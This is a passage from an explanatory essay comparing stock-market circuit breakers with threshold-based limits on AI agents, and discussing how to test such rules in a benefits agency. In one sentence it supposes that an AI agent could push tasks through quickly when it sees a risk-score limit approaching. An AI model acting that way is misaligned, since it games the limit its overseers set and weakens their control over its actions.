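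The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020. An industry working group reviewed the halts and concluded that they had worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. The exchanges and trading firms behind the review had helped design the system, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the American thresholds are further apart than China's were. Trading halts for 15 minutes when the market has fallen 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. After the first halt, the market can therefore fall another 6 percentage points before the next one, compared with 2 in China.

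These studies suggest that an AI limit tied to current conditions may backfire if people can see the threshold approaching, can act before it is reached, and lose something when the limit takes effect. Someone walking towards a robot arm has no reason to hurry before it slows down, but staff who rely on an AI agent might rush to use it before a limit applies. For example, if the agent can no longer make payments once the day's risk score reaches 70, a manager with invoices waiting may push them all through at once when the score is 65. An agent trained to finish its tasks might do something similar if it could see the score.

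Traders also compete to leave the market first. Most users of a benefits system or a help desk have no such race, so the effect should usually be weaker for those users. China's experience still gives designers reason to leave wide gaps between thresholds, reduce permissions in steps and test a rule on a small scale. The regulator applied its circuit breaker to the whole market on the first day and withdrew it after four trading days.

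### Why nobody can yet rank the two approaches

None of these studies compares how much a procedural requirement and a behavioural limit reduce harm from the same AI system. The robot experiments compared different limits but mostly measured production time, and the AgentRunner test varied the amount of review but not the agent's permissions. Bennear compared planning laws with having no such laws, not with an emissions cap. Studies of New York's law measured compliance, and studies of circuit breakers measured their effect on prices.

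The benefits agency could in principle test this directly by dividing its offices at random. In half of them, the assistant would have to pass a pilot and a committee review but could then refuse claims alone. In the other half, it would skip both steps but could never refuse a claim without a caseworker. After a year, researchers would compare wrongful refusals, waiting times and cost between the two groups.

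The worst harms are rare, so a difference in their rates is hard to detect. If one claim in 10,000 ends with a family losing its home, and one approach halves that rate, researchers would need about 460,000 claims in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 50,000 claims a year, the trial would take more than 18 years, and the software would have changed many times by then.

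Researchers could instead count a more common event, such as a wrongful refusal corrected on appeal. If that happened to one claim in 100, by the same calculation they would need about 4,600 claims in each group, or a little over two months of the agency's work. For industries where disasters are rare, the National Academies similarly recommend tracking near misses to see whether regulators' rules are having an effect. They add that near misses may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to serve as enforceable targets. In the benefits agency, for example, the families most likely to lose their homes may be the least able to appeal, so their cases would be missing from the count.
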